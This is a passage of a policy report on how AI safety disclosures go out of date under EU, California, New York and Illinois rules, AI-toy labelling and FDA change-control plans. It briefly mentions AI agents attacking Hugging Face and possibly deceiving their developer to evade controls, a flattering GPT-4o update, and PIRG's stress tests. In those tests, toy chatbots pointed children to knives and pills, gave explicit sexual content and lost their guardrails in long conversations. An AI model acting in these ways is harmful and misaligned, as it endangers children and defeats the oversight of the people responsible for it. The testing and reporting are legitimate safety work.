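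The ten-year rule keeps old documentation available to regulators. If Anthropic had recorded Fable 5's hidden safeguard in such documentation, the AI Office, but not a journalist, could have requested the old description years after Anthropic removed it from the public card.

The rules also require little disclosure about the many modified models on Hugging Face. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if they meet the Act's conditions and are not among the most powerful. Someone who modifies a model and becomes its legal provider has to document only the modification.

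### Events that force a new safety report

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models, such as helping with biological attacks or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

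Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement is valuable because the provider has to work out in advance what would make its safety claim out of date. Anthropic did something similar in its pilot sabotage report when it stated which future models its conclusion covered.

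The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". One such ground is that a condition on the provider's own list has come true. The Code gives four other examples, each of which resembles a case described earlier:

| Ground for updating the Model Report | Similar case |
|---|---|
| The model's abilities or tendencies change, for example because it gets more training or new tools | Two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 |
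| People use the model differently, or companies build it into different systems | OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| New developments cast serious doubt on the tests or the risk assessment | An audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken |

The resemblance is only partial, because a higher score on puzzle games or a faulty coding benchmark would require an update only if it affected the argument about systemic risk. Still, the last ground covers a case that Abraham and Bucknall's three proposed triggers miss, since a provider may have to revise its report when a test turns out to be bad, even if the model has not changed.

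Because the third ground includes "similar" models, it extends to incidents at other companies. For example, an attack by OpenAI's agents could oblige Anthropic to reconsider its report on a Claude model with comparable abilities.

When a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. When another event requires an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time". Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, about as often as Anthropic publishes its voluntary Risk Reports. They can skip this regular update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

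Each update has a version number, a date and a change log explaining what changed and why. The provider sends it to the AI Office, normally unredacted, within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has all the company's internal approvals, so slow approvals also delay the regulator's copy.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory must publish a summary of the report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The Code sets no deadline for the summary and doesn't require it to include the change log. After the Hugging Face attack, a provider in OpenAI's position could have sent the AI Office a thoroughly revised report on GPT-5.6 and left the public system card unchanged. The revised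 report would still have been worthwhile, because the AI Office, unlike a customer, can demand changes.

The chapter does help some outsiders look for outdated claims. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This is close to the legal safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall want, but it covers only evaluators the company selects.

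### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a public registry of "high-risk" AI systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. General-purpose models, such as the one underlying ChatGPT, don't need an entry, but a recruitment tool built on one might.

Under the 2024 text, the provider registers the system before putting it on the market. An entry includes:

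- the provider's name and contact details
- the system's trade name and intended purpose
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
- whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled
- the EU countries where it is available
- a copy of the provider's declaration that it meets the legal requirements
- in most cases, the instructions for use.

The registry entry has no field for safety scores, but readers can use it to find the system's instructions, which must state how accurate the system was in testing.

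The provider must keep the entry up to date, but there is no fixed interval for updates. Public authorities that use high-risk systems register their use separately and must keep those entries current too. Anyone can view most of the database, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go in a section that only officials can see. Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead.

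The database is the best of the EU's arrangements for ordinary readers. A job applicant who looks up a recruitment tool sees the corrected entry without having to know that it needed correcting. But the Act's rules on the database don't require it to show what an entry used to contain, so the applicant may not be able to find out what the provider was claiming when the tool rejected them.

Readers will have to wait for it, though, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, the high-risk duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws now apply from 2 August 2028, but those products don't have to be in the database. The duties for general-purpose models were already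 in force and stayed in force.

The legislators' main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Omnibus also changed the registration requirement, so the list above may differ from the final entry in some details.

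### What California requires developers to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

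The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, would not have counted as a catastrophic risk even if the law had been in force.

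These provisions do not require a new transparency report when new evidence emerges about an unchanged model. If an outside researcher breaks a model's safeguards a month after launch, the developer can leave the original report in place. Under the EU's Code, the same discovery could require a new Model Report, although the public might not see it.

SB 53 is stricter about a developer's safety policy, which it calls a frontier AI framework. A large developer must publish its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied when Anthropic dropped its promise about capability thresholds, Anthropic would have had to explain its decision publicly, provided that dropping the promise counted as a material change. The law doesn't require a developer to keep the old framework online,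 so readers might still need an archived copy to see exactly what changed.

Other updates go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. These reports are exempt from public records requests. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so the state's information can also become outdated.

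The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack apparently caused none of these, and would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires providers to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

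### Whether leaving an old claim online can break the law

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

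Suppose a developer truthfully writes in a system card that no tester has broken its safeguards against biological misuse. Two months later someone does, and the developer leaves the card unchanged. On the most natural reading, this doesn't breach the ban, because the law prohibits *making* a false statement and this one was true when the developer made it. The exception also refers to the circumstances in which the developer made the statement, not to what it learned later. And the legislature could have written a duty to update such statements, as it did for frameworks, where developers have 30 days to publish changes.

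However, California's attorney general could reasonably argue that the developer keeps making the statement for as long as the web page is up, because the page reaches new readers every day. A developer that knows the claim is false could hardly rely on good faith. This argument would be stronger for a page that readers expect to be current, such as OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, than for a dated launch report. In the example, adding "as of 9 June" to the original sentence would probably defeat the argument.

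The risk is greater when a developer uses an old claim again. Repeating the claim in a new system card or a letter to a customer is clearly a new statement. It is less clear whether reissuing an old document with small corrections also counts as one. When Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card on 25 June, for example, it left in the claim that the cybersecurity safeguards were extremely hard to break. Arguably, Anthropic made every statement in the card again that day. But it may have had good reason to believe that the claim was still true, in which case the ban wouldn't apply.

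Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a different case because it overlooked the unscreened contractor platforms from the start. If the mistake was reasonable, the good-faith exception would protect the original rating. But SB 53 sets no express deadline for correcting a statement after a developer discovers an honest mistake, and adding one would be useful.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer faces a civil penalty if it makes a banned statement or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. Developers can therefore make their own promises enforceable by putting them in their frameworks. For example, if a large developer wrote in its framework that it would correct outdated safety claims within 14 days, the state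 could penalise it for taking longer. Unfortunately, this also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The most relevant difference is that the final version of the Act, signed in March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might therefore be able to specify when a modification is substantial.

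California has no agency with equivalent power to make rules on this question. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review some of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the department only makes recommendations, and the law contains no definition of "substantially modified" for it to review.

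Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

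The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That is different from checking every figure in a system card, so an auditor might find that a developer had broken a promise to retest its safeguards but miss an out-of-date published score. The audits are also annual, so Anthropic's eleven-month lapse on the contractor platforms could have started and ended between two of them.

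Illinois requires developers to keep full audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, publish redacted versions, and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Counting the five years from the end of deployment is sensible. In California, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for only five years, even if the model is still in use.

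Illinois also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Software could then compare the summaries for two versions of a model and show what changed, which would be much easier than comparing two 300-page PDFs.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Hoodline's article gives 2027. It probably describes an earlier version of the bill, since the local radio station Rewind 93.5 reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that lawmakers moved a date from 2027 to 2028.

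### What counts as a substantial change

The laws use similar words for different tests. The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" of a high-risk product as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the product's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A provider that makes such a change needs a new assessment. Whether a change counts depends on its effect rather than its size.

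The Code's test for general-purpose models also depends on the effect of a change, in this case on the provider's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. A change matters if it seriously weakens that argument. Providers that make a detailed argument may therefore have to update it more often than those that make a vague one, because there are more steps for a change to undermine.

SB 53 has no such test. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. One developer could use a rise in benchmark scores and another the amount of extra training. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they have no published criteria. Developers can adapt their criteria as the technology changes, but one that sets a high threshold could change a model considerably without having to publish a new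 report.

### One classifier change under each law

To see how the laws differ in practice, suppose that a large provider uses a classifier to screen requests to its model for content about biological weapons. The provider reports in its system card that the classifier blocked 99 of 100 harmful test requests. Biology students complain that it also blocks their homework, so the provider makes it less sensitive. It now blocks 95 of the 100, which means five times as many harmful requests get through, although the model's weights and name have not changed.

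| Law or code | Does the provider have to update anything? | Who receives the update? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: description of safeguards | Yes | The AI Office, if it asks |
| EU Code: Model Report | Yes, before making the change, if it materially undermines the safety argument | The AI Office; perhaps the public, in summary |
| EU Code: Model Documentation Form | Probably not | No one |
| EU database | Only if a registered product's entry becomes inaccurate | The public, for most products |
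| California | Only if the developer's own criteria cover such a change | The public |
| New York | Unclear; the new office might make a rule | The public, if the law requires a report |
| Illinois | Unclear, but an auditor may examine the change later | The public, through the redacted audit report |

Of these texts, only the EU's Code clearly applies to the classifier. It lists filtering requests and answers as an example of a safety measure, and counts a model with different safety measures as a different version. If the provider's argument relied on the 99% figure, the provider would have to assess the model again and finish the new report before making the classifier less sensitive. If the argument relied mainly on the model being bad at biology, the provider might only have to note the change in its internal records.

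In California, the developer could reasonably conclude that it hadn't modified the model. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and the modifications it mentions, such as fine-tuning, are changes to the model itself. A classifier is separate software. On that reading, the old figure of 99% could stay in the system card without a note, but the developer would risk breaching the ban on misleading statements by repeating it in a new document.

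The company that sells the recruitment tool is responsible for its entry in the EU database, but it may not know that the classifier has changed, because another company controls the classifier and may not announce the change. This change hardly matters for the tool, since recruiters seldom ask about pathogens, but a change to a filter that affected how the tool described applicants would matter.

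The result also depends on the direction of the change. A stricter classifier would strengthen the provider's safety argument, so the Code wouldn't require an early update to the Model Report. But the system card would understate how often the model refuses biology questions, which matters to the students and researchers who use the model. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed rule for changes to components would require a public record in both cases.

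### Enforcement, cost and confidentiality

These laws have had little time to produce results. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws will follow a year later. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amended AI Act lets the AI Office charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. This penalty is well suited to outdated documents because it grows the longer a company takes to update them.

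*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with what leading AI companies had said in public documents. It provides a baseline of the measures companies had already adopted or promised, but doesn't assess compliance with the final Code. Outsiders will find it hard to study compliance because the full Model Reports are confidential. They could check whether a company published a summary, but not whether it updated the full report on time. The redacted audits in Illinois may eventually give researchers more evidence.

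Industry groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 while it was a bill, and the AI safety groups Encode Justice and Secure AI Project were among its sponsors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The EU's Code excuses providers from the six-monthly update when the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, and lets them reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This largely answers the usual objection to fixed reporting intervals, which is that they take safety staff away from more useful work to write reports that repeat the last one. The number of companies affected could become a bigger problem. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warn that hundreds of models may pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to raise the threshold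 or find a better measure. They also want the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, so the rules don't go out of date.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason for keeping some updates private. A detailed description of a weakened classifier would show attackers where to try, and a full account of a model's design could help competitors. All the laws allow for this to some extent. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. After Anthropic and others raised concerns, Illinois lawmakers clarified how auditors must protect proprietary information.

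But these reasons don't justify leaving the public text unchanged. In the classifier example, the provider could add one dated line to its system card: "We changed the biology classifier on 3 March; the results below describe the earlier version." An attacker would learn very little from this, and a reader would know not to rely on the 99% figure. None of the four jurisdictions clearly requires such a line.

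## Packaging and QR codes on products that contain AI

Once a toy is in someone's home, its maker can't add a dated line to the box, as a developer can to a system card on its website. A typical AI toy is a stuffed animal or small robot with a microphone, a speaker and a Wi-Fi connection. It sends what the child says to a large language model on a remote server and plays back the answer, so the company can replace the model without changing the toy or its packaging.

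Most facts about a toy stay true for years. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) notes that US rules allow at most 100 parts per million of lead in children's toys, and a toy that meets this limit at the factory should still meet it years later. Even Hello Barbie, Mattel's talking doll from 2015, picked its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so anyone with the script could have checked everything the doll might say. That isn't possible with a chatbot, because it composes a new answer each time.

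### The FoloToy Kumma affair

In 2025, Murray and colleagues at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys to test. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* quotes FoloToy's description of "our adorable bear" and its advanced artificial intelligence. FoloToy gave no recommended age, and its website didn't claim robust guardrails, the measures that keep a chatbot away from unsuitable subjects. The testers therefore had hardly any written safety claim to disprove. Parents had to judge from the product itself, and most people would assume that a teddy bear is suitable for a small child.

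Curio, which makes a plush rocket called Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), was more specific, so testers could check its claim. It told parents in its app that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". This was slightly too strong. Grok usually changed the subject, but with the user's age set to five, it discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology.

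PIRG's researchers tested Kumma in short exchanges and in conversations of up to an hour. It told them where to find knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. In the long conversations, it discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced sexual topics that the researchers hadn't mentioned. These results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default model, but owners could choose a different one on a website. With a model from the French company Mistral, Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. A safety claim on Kumma's box would have had to be true for every model owners could choose, including any that FoloToy added later.

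Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week for violating its policies. By 19 November FoloToy had withdrawn its AI toys from sale and begun a safety audit. The toys were back on sale no more than nine days later. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*, quotes the company's explanation that it had completed "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules".

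FoloToy also changed its claims when it relaunched Kumma. According to Swissinfo's *Brinquedos com IA provocam polêmica e fabricantes prometem reforçar segurança*, the company recommended a minimum age of three, and its chief executive, Wang Le, said it had added a much larger vocabulary to its filters. FoloToy made this stronger claim about age just after Kumma had failed a safety test. Wang objected that PIRG's testers had used words children wouldn't use. PIRG had already conceded this about some of its sexual questions, but a child could easily ask where to find knives.

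### Which model was in the bear

To know whether PIRG's findings still applied, a shopper had to find out which model Kumma now used, and FoloToy gave several answers. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reports that the phrase "powered by GPT-4o" was on the website after the relaunch. At about the same time, Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options on the page where owners choose a model. In January 2026, Wang said the company had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

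Some of these statements may be compatible, since owners can switch models and Wang may have used "GPT-5" loosely to mean GPT-5.1. But PIRG got its worst results with GPT-4o, so it mattered a good deal whether that model was still in use. Shoppers couldn't rely on FoloToy's website, even though the company could edit it in minutes.

The FoloToy case also shows that a toymaker doesn't fully control a product that relies on another company's model. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the toymaker needed another supplier or a new agreement with OpenAI. If FoloToy had printed "GPT-4o" on the box, the suspension could have made the label wrong immediately.

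### The 2026 tests

ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven AI toys the following year and found improvements in Kumma and in Miko 3, a small robot. But all seven toys, including Kumma, told testers where to find potentially dangerous household items, according to Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* (2026).

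Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, both for children as young as three, failed by getting into sexually explicit conversations. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* adds that the Bunny's guardrails began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the Panda's after 30 to 40. Both toys might have passed a test of short exchanges, so a test result means little unless the company says how long the conversations lasted.

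The Panda also remembers earlier conversations, even a month later, and switching it off and on didn't restore its guardrails. Two Pandas with the same model could therefore behave differently if an older brother had talked to one of them, and the model's version number wouldn't show the difference.

Packaging can omit any mention of the chatbot. R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, warned shoppers about phrases such as "interactive talking companion" and "emotional friend". These phrases never go out of date, but parents can't learn from them that the toy generates its own answers.

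Criticism of a toy can also go out of date. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that studies children and technology, judged 27% of the answers from the AI toys it tested unsuitable for children. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) names the toys as Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. By PIRG's next round of tests, Miko 3 no longer pressed children to stay when they wanted to leave, and parents could turn off its chatbot while keeping the stored games and stories. A parent who read only the January review wouldn't know that the chatbot could be turned off.

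As far as published accounts show, no regulator forced these changes. Danny Katz of Colorado's PIRG says in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* (2026) that there are "very few rules and regulations" on safety testing for AI toys. The state laws on frontier models target the companies that train them, so they don't help much with a toymaker that rents one. In October 2025, two US senators announced a bill that would ban chatbot companions for minors. Murray and colleagues note that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has no automatic power to order recalls and that nearly all recalls are voluntary.

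Shops acted faster, with Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removing listings for the toys PIRG had flagged after it shared its 2026 findings with them. The removals protect new customers, but a family that already owns a Panda may never hear about them.

### A printed mark and an online record

A label for a product that will change can carry a few lasting facts and a QR code that opens an online record. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took this approach with the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary cybersecurity label for consumer products that connect wirelessly to the internet. A connected toy with a chatbot might qualify, but the mark covers security and wouldn't tell parents whether the chatbot discusses dangerous subjects such as knives.

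The FCC (2024) set out a two-step process for getting the US Cyber Trust Mark. A recognised laboratory tests the product, and the company then applies to a label administrator, an outside organisation approved by the FCC. The FCC's *Supporting statement* (2024) describes a "single binary label", so a product either gets the mark or doesn't, and the mark means that it met the FCC's baseline for cybersecurity. The QR code beside the mark leads to a public registry, which the final rule calls "dynamic" and "decentralized" (FCC, 2024). According to The Verge's *The FCC’s new US Cyber Trust Mark program is moving forward*, shoppers will be able to look up how a product gets its updates and how long the maker will support it.

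The end of support is a difficult case for this design. Suppose the maker of a baby monitor promises security updates until June 2028, and a shop sells its last one that August. The mark on the box isn't exactly false, because the monitor did pass its test, but the buyer would have to scan the code to learn that the device will get no more fixes.

The maker could avoid this by printing "security updates until at least June 2028" next to the mark. If it later extended support, the printed date would be too early and might lead a few people to replace a good monitor, but that is a much smaller problem than a family relying on an unsupported one. In general, a company can safely print a minimum it is sure to meet and put any improvement in the online record.

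The programme has had trouble keeping an operator. Neenan (2026) reports that the FCC paused it in June 2025 over concerns about the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it. UL stepped down on 19 December. One of the 11 label administrators that the FCC (2026) had conditionally approved also withdrew. On 13 April 2026, more than two years after adopting the label, the FCC (2026) selected the ioXt Alliance as the new lead and said it looked forward to finalising implementation. Someone has to keep a registry running for as long as people own the products, but the programme lost its lead administrator before it was fully in place.

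### Whether shoppers scan the code

Some of the most detailed evidence on printed codes comes from food packaging. Although it doesn't concern AI, a code on a toy that contains AI would depend on the same reader habits.

A 2016 US law requires food companies to disclose bioengineered ingredients and lets them choose between text, a symbol and a digital link such as a QR code. It required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to study by July 2017 whether shoppers could get the information from a link. Daily Intake's *GMO Labeling Law Update* (2017) reports that the Center for Food Safety sued to make USDA release the study, and that USDA did so on 6 September.

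For USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017), researchers interviewed 40 shoppers in depth, observed more than 75, and visited 42 shops. They also asked 994 people online what difficulties they would expect with a digital link. They chose participants who were likely to be interested in bioengineered food.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Online participants who mentioned no difficulty | 62% |
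| Interviewed shoppers who didn't recognise the code or didn't connect it with food information | 40 of 40 |
| Interviewed shoppers who didn't know what a QR code was | 29 of 40 |
| Observed shoppers who struggled with scanning apps | 85% |
| Shops where staff knew that codes could give food information | 2 of 42 |
| Shops with a scanner for customers | 0 of 42 |

Most people expected no trouble, as the first row shows, but nearly everyone the researchers watched ran into some. A company that surveys customers about whether they would scan a code will probably get too hopeful an answer.

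The results don't represent the whole country, though. USDA deliberately looked for people who might have difficulty, and three of its four locations had poor internet access. The 85% figure is also largely out of date, because only one of the 40 shoppers had a phone that could read a code without an extra app, and most phone cameras can now do it.

Some of the problems in the study would remain even with better cameras. One man regularly scanned QR codes for discounts but didn't know that a code on a food package might tell him about the food. Shoppers and shop staff tended to overlook the words printed around the codes. The law's suggested wording, "Scan here for more food information", doesn't mention bioengineering. For an AI toy, "Scan for this toy's current AI model and safety tests" would be clearer than "Scan for more information", though some people would still miss it.

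A telephone number may not be a good substitute. One USDA researcher called the number on a package from a shop in rural Appalachia, waited more than seven minutes and reached someone who didn't know the answer. The answer came six weeks later, in a voicemail left at 6 a.m. on a Saturday.

USDA also cites a 2016 survey in which 15% of Americans had scanned a code in the past year to find a product's ingredients or nutrition information. As a rough illustration, if 15% of a toy's buyers scanned its code, 850 of every 1,000 would miss a warning that appeared only online. The share may well be higher now, but it would have to be much higher before a company could rely on the code for anything urgent.

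### What to print

The box needs to include what a buyer should know before paying and what someone without a phone, such as a grandparent or babysitter, might need later. Facts that change often or take a page to explain can go in the online record.

| Fact about an AI toy | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has a chatbot that makes up its own answers | Box | Some packaging obscures this |
| The recommended age, and the model supplier's own age limit | Box | The two can differ widely |
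| Whether it has a microphone or camera, and when it records | Box | Visitors don't see the online record |
| What works without the internet or a subscription | Box | This affects what the buyer gets for the price |
| How long the maker promises to run and update the chatbot | Box | The toy may stop talking afterwards |
| Which model it uses now, and since when | Online | The company can change it at any time |
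| Safety tests, with dates and conversation lengths | Online | They apply only to the version in the test |
| Which companies receive recordings | Online | The list can change |

PIRG's 2025 tests give examples for several rows. OpenAI told the researchers that it doesn't permit anyone under 13 to use its models. Yet Curio sells its Grok toy for children as young as three and lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. One toy surprised the researchers by joining in a conversation nearby. Miko charges $14.99 a month for extra content, which its robot sometimes suggested to users who hadn't subscribed. The researchers couldn't find the name of the model behind Miko 3 on the packaging or the product page.

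Some facts in the "Box" rows can change too. A company might raise its subscription price or add a camera feature through an update. Printing a fact is useful partly because it makes such changes awkward. If the box states that parents can switch off the chatbot, a company that later removes the switch has broken a promise that every owner can point to. The box could also state which features may change, as some medical AI labels do. If a company can't promise to keep a feature, it should print the feature only with a date.

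People also have little reason to scan a code twice, so they can miss changes to the online record. A parent might read the record in the shop, find that the toy uses a model with good test results, and never learn that the company later replaced that model. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems would likewise help only people who look something up.

AI toys are already online, and many have an app for parents. A company that can send a new model to a toy can also notify its owner of the change. Newsmax's *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026) describes software from a company called Olli that alerts parents when a conversation includes inappropriate words. A notice such as "Your bear switched to a different AI model today" should be much easier to build than that software. If a fault is serious, the company could turn off the chatbot until a parent has read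 the warning.

### Dead links and rewritten records

A printed QR code usually contains a fixed web address, but the page at that address may change or disappear. PIRG wondered in 2025 whether the toys it had tested would stay on the market, and a small company that closes may stop paying for its website. Parents who scan the code will then get an error message, which doesn't tell them whether the toy is unsafe, unsupported or fine. If the domain name expires, someone else could buy it and put any content on the page.

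Manufacturers can print the product's exact name and a record number on the box in ordinary text, so people can search for the record elsewhere if the QR code stops working. They could also print advice to treat the product as unsupported if owners can't find a record. A public registry that keeps its own copies would be better, because the records would remain available if the company closed. The FCC chose a decentralised registry for its Cyber Trust Mark, which may make the mark less dependent on a single operator but could also leave some records with companies that later close.

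A working link can also mislead people. If the seller controls the page, it can replace "GPT-4o" with another name or delete a bad test result, and later visitors will see no sign of the old text. PIRG seems to have anticipated this with Miko 3. It linked some of its statements to copies of Miko's website that the Internet Archive saved in November 2025, so readers can still see what the company was telling customers at the time. For Kumma, PIRG linked to FoloToy's sales page, which FoloToy may have changed since.

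A dated history, like the one Hugging Face keeps for model cards, would fix most of this. A parent whose child had a disturbing conversation in May could look up which model and tests the company listed that month, but would still have to trust the company to list the right model. Owners of toys like the Kumma teddy bear choose the model, so a QR code on the box can't show which one a particular toy is using. The app could display the model's name with a link to the matching record.

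## Medical AI: labels that state in advance what may change

In the United States, makers of medical devices can have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future changes in advance. A company that sells software for reading scans normally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each one must pass and the effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

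### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the current edition, from August 2025.

The first part describes the modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining the model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner or adding the patient's age as an input. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan couldn't cover turning a lung-scan reader into a heart-scan reader.

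The second part is the modification protocol, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass marks in this protocol before the new model exists. If a new version fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed, as does Anthropic's earlier rule on retesting.

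The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The guidance is not itself binding, but it is based on a law that is. If a maker departs from its authorised plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded" and can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

### Telling users and updating the label

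The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan, so that users know an update may change how the device performs or what inputs it needs. That statement can stay the same for years, but after each change the maker should update the rest of the label with the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how users will hear about it, for example through a version history.

The label should leave out changes that the plan allows but the maker hasn't made yet, because users might think the device already includes them. The FDA also recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance each new version must reach, and how users will learn of updates. Makers can withhold trade secrets.

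### Fibresolve, a device for reading lung scans

Imvaria's Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs. It analyses a CT scan and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* reports how the software performed at launch on the thin-slice scans that the label allows. It identified 55% of patients with IPF (its sensitivity) and returned "Inconclusive" for 82% of patients without IPF (its specificity).

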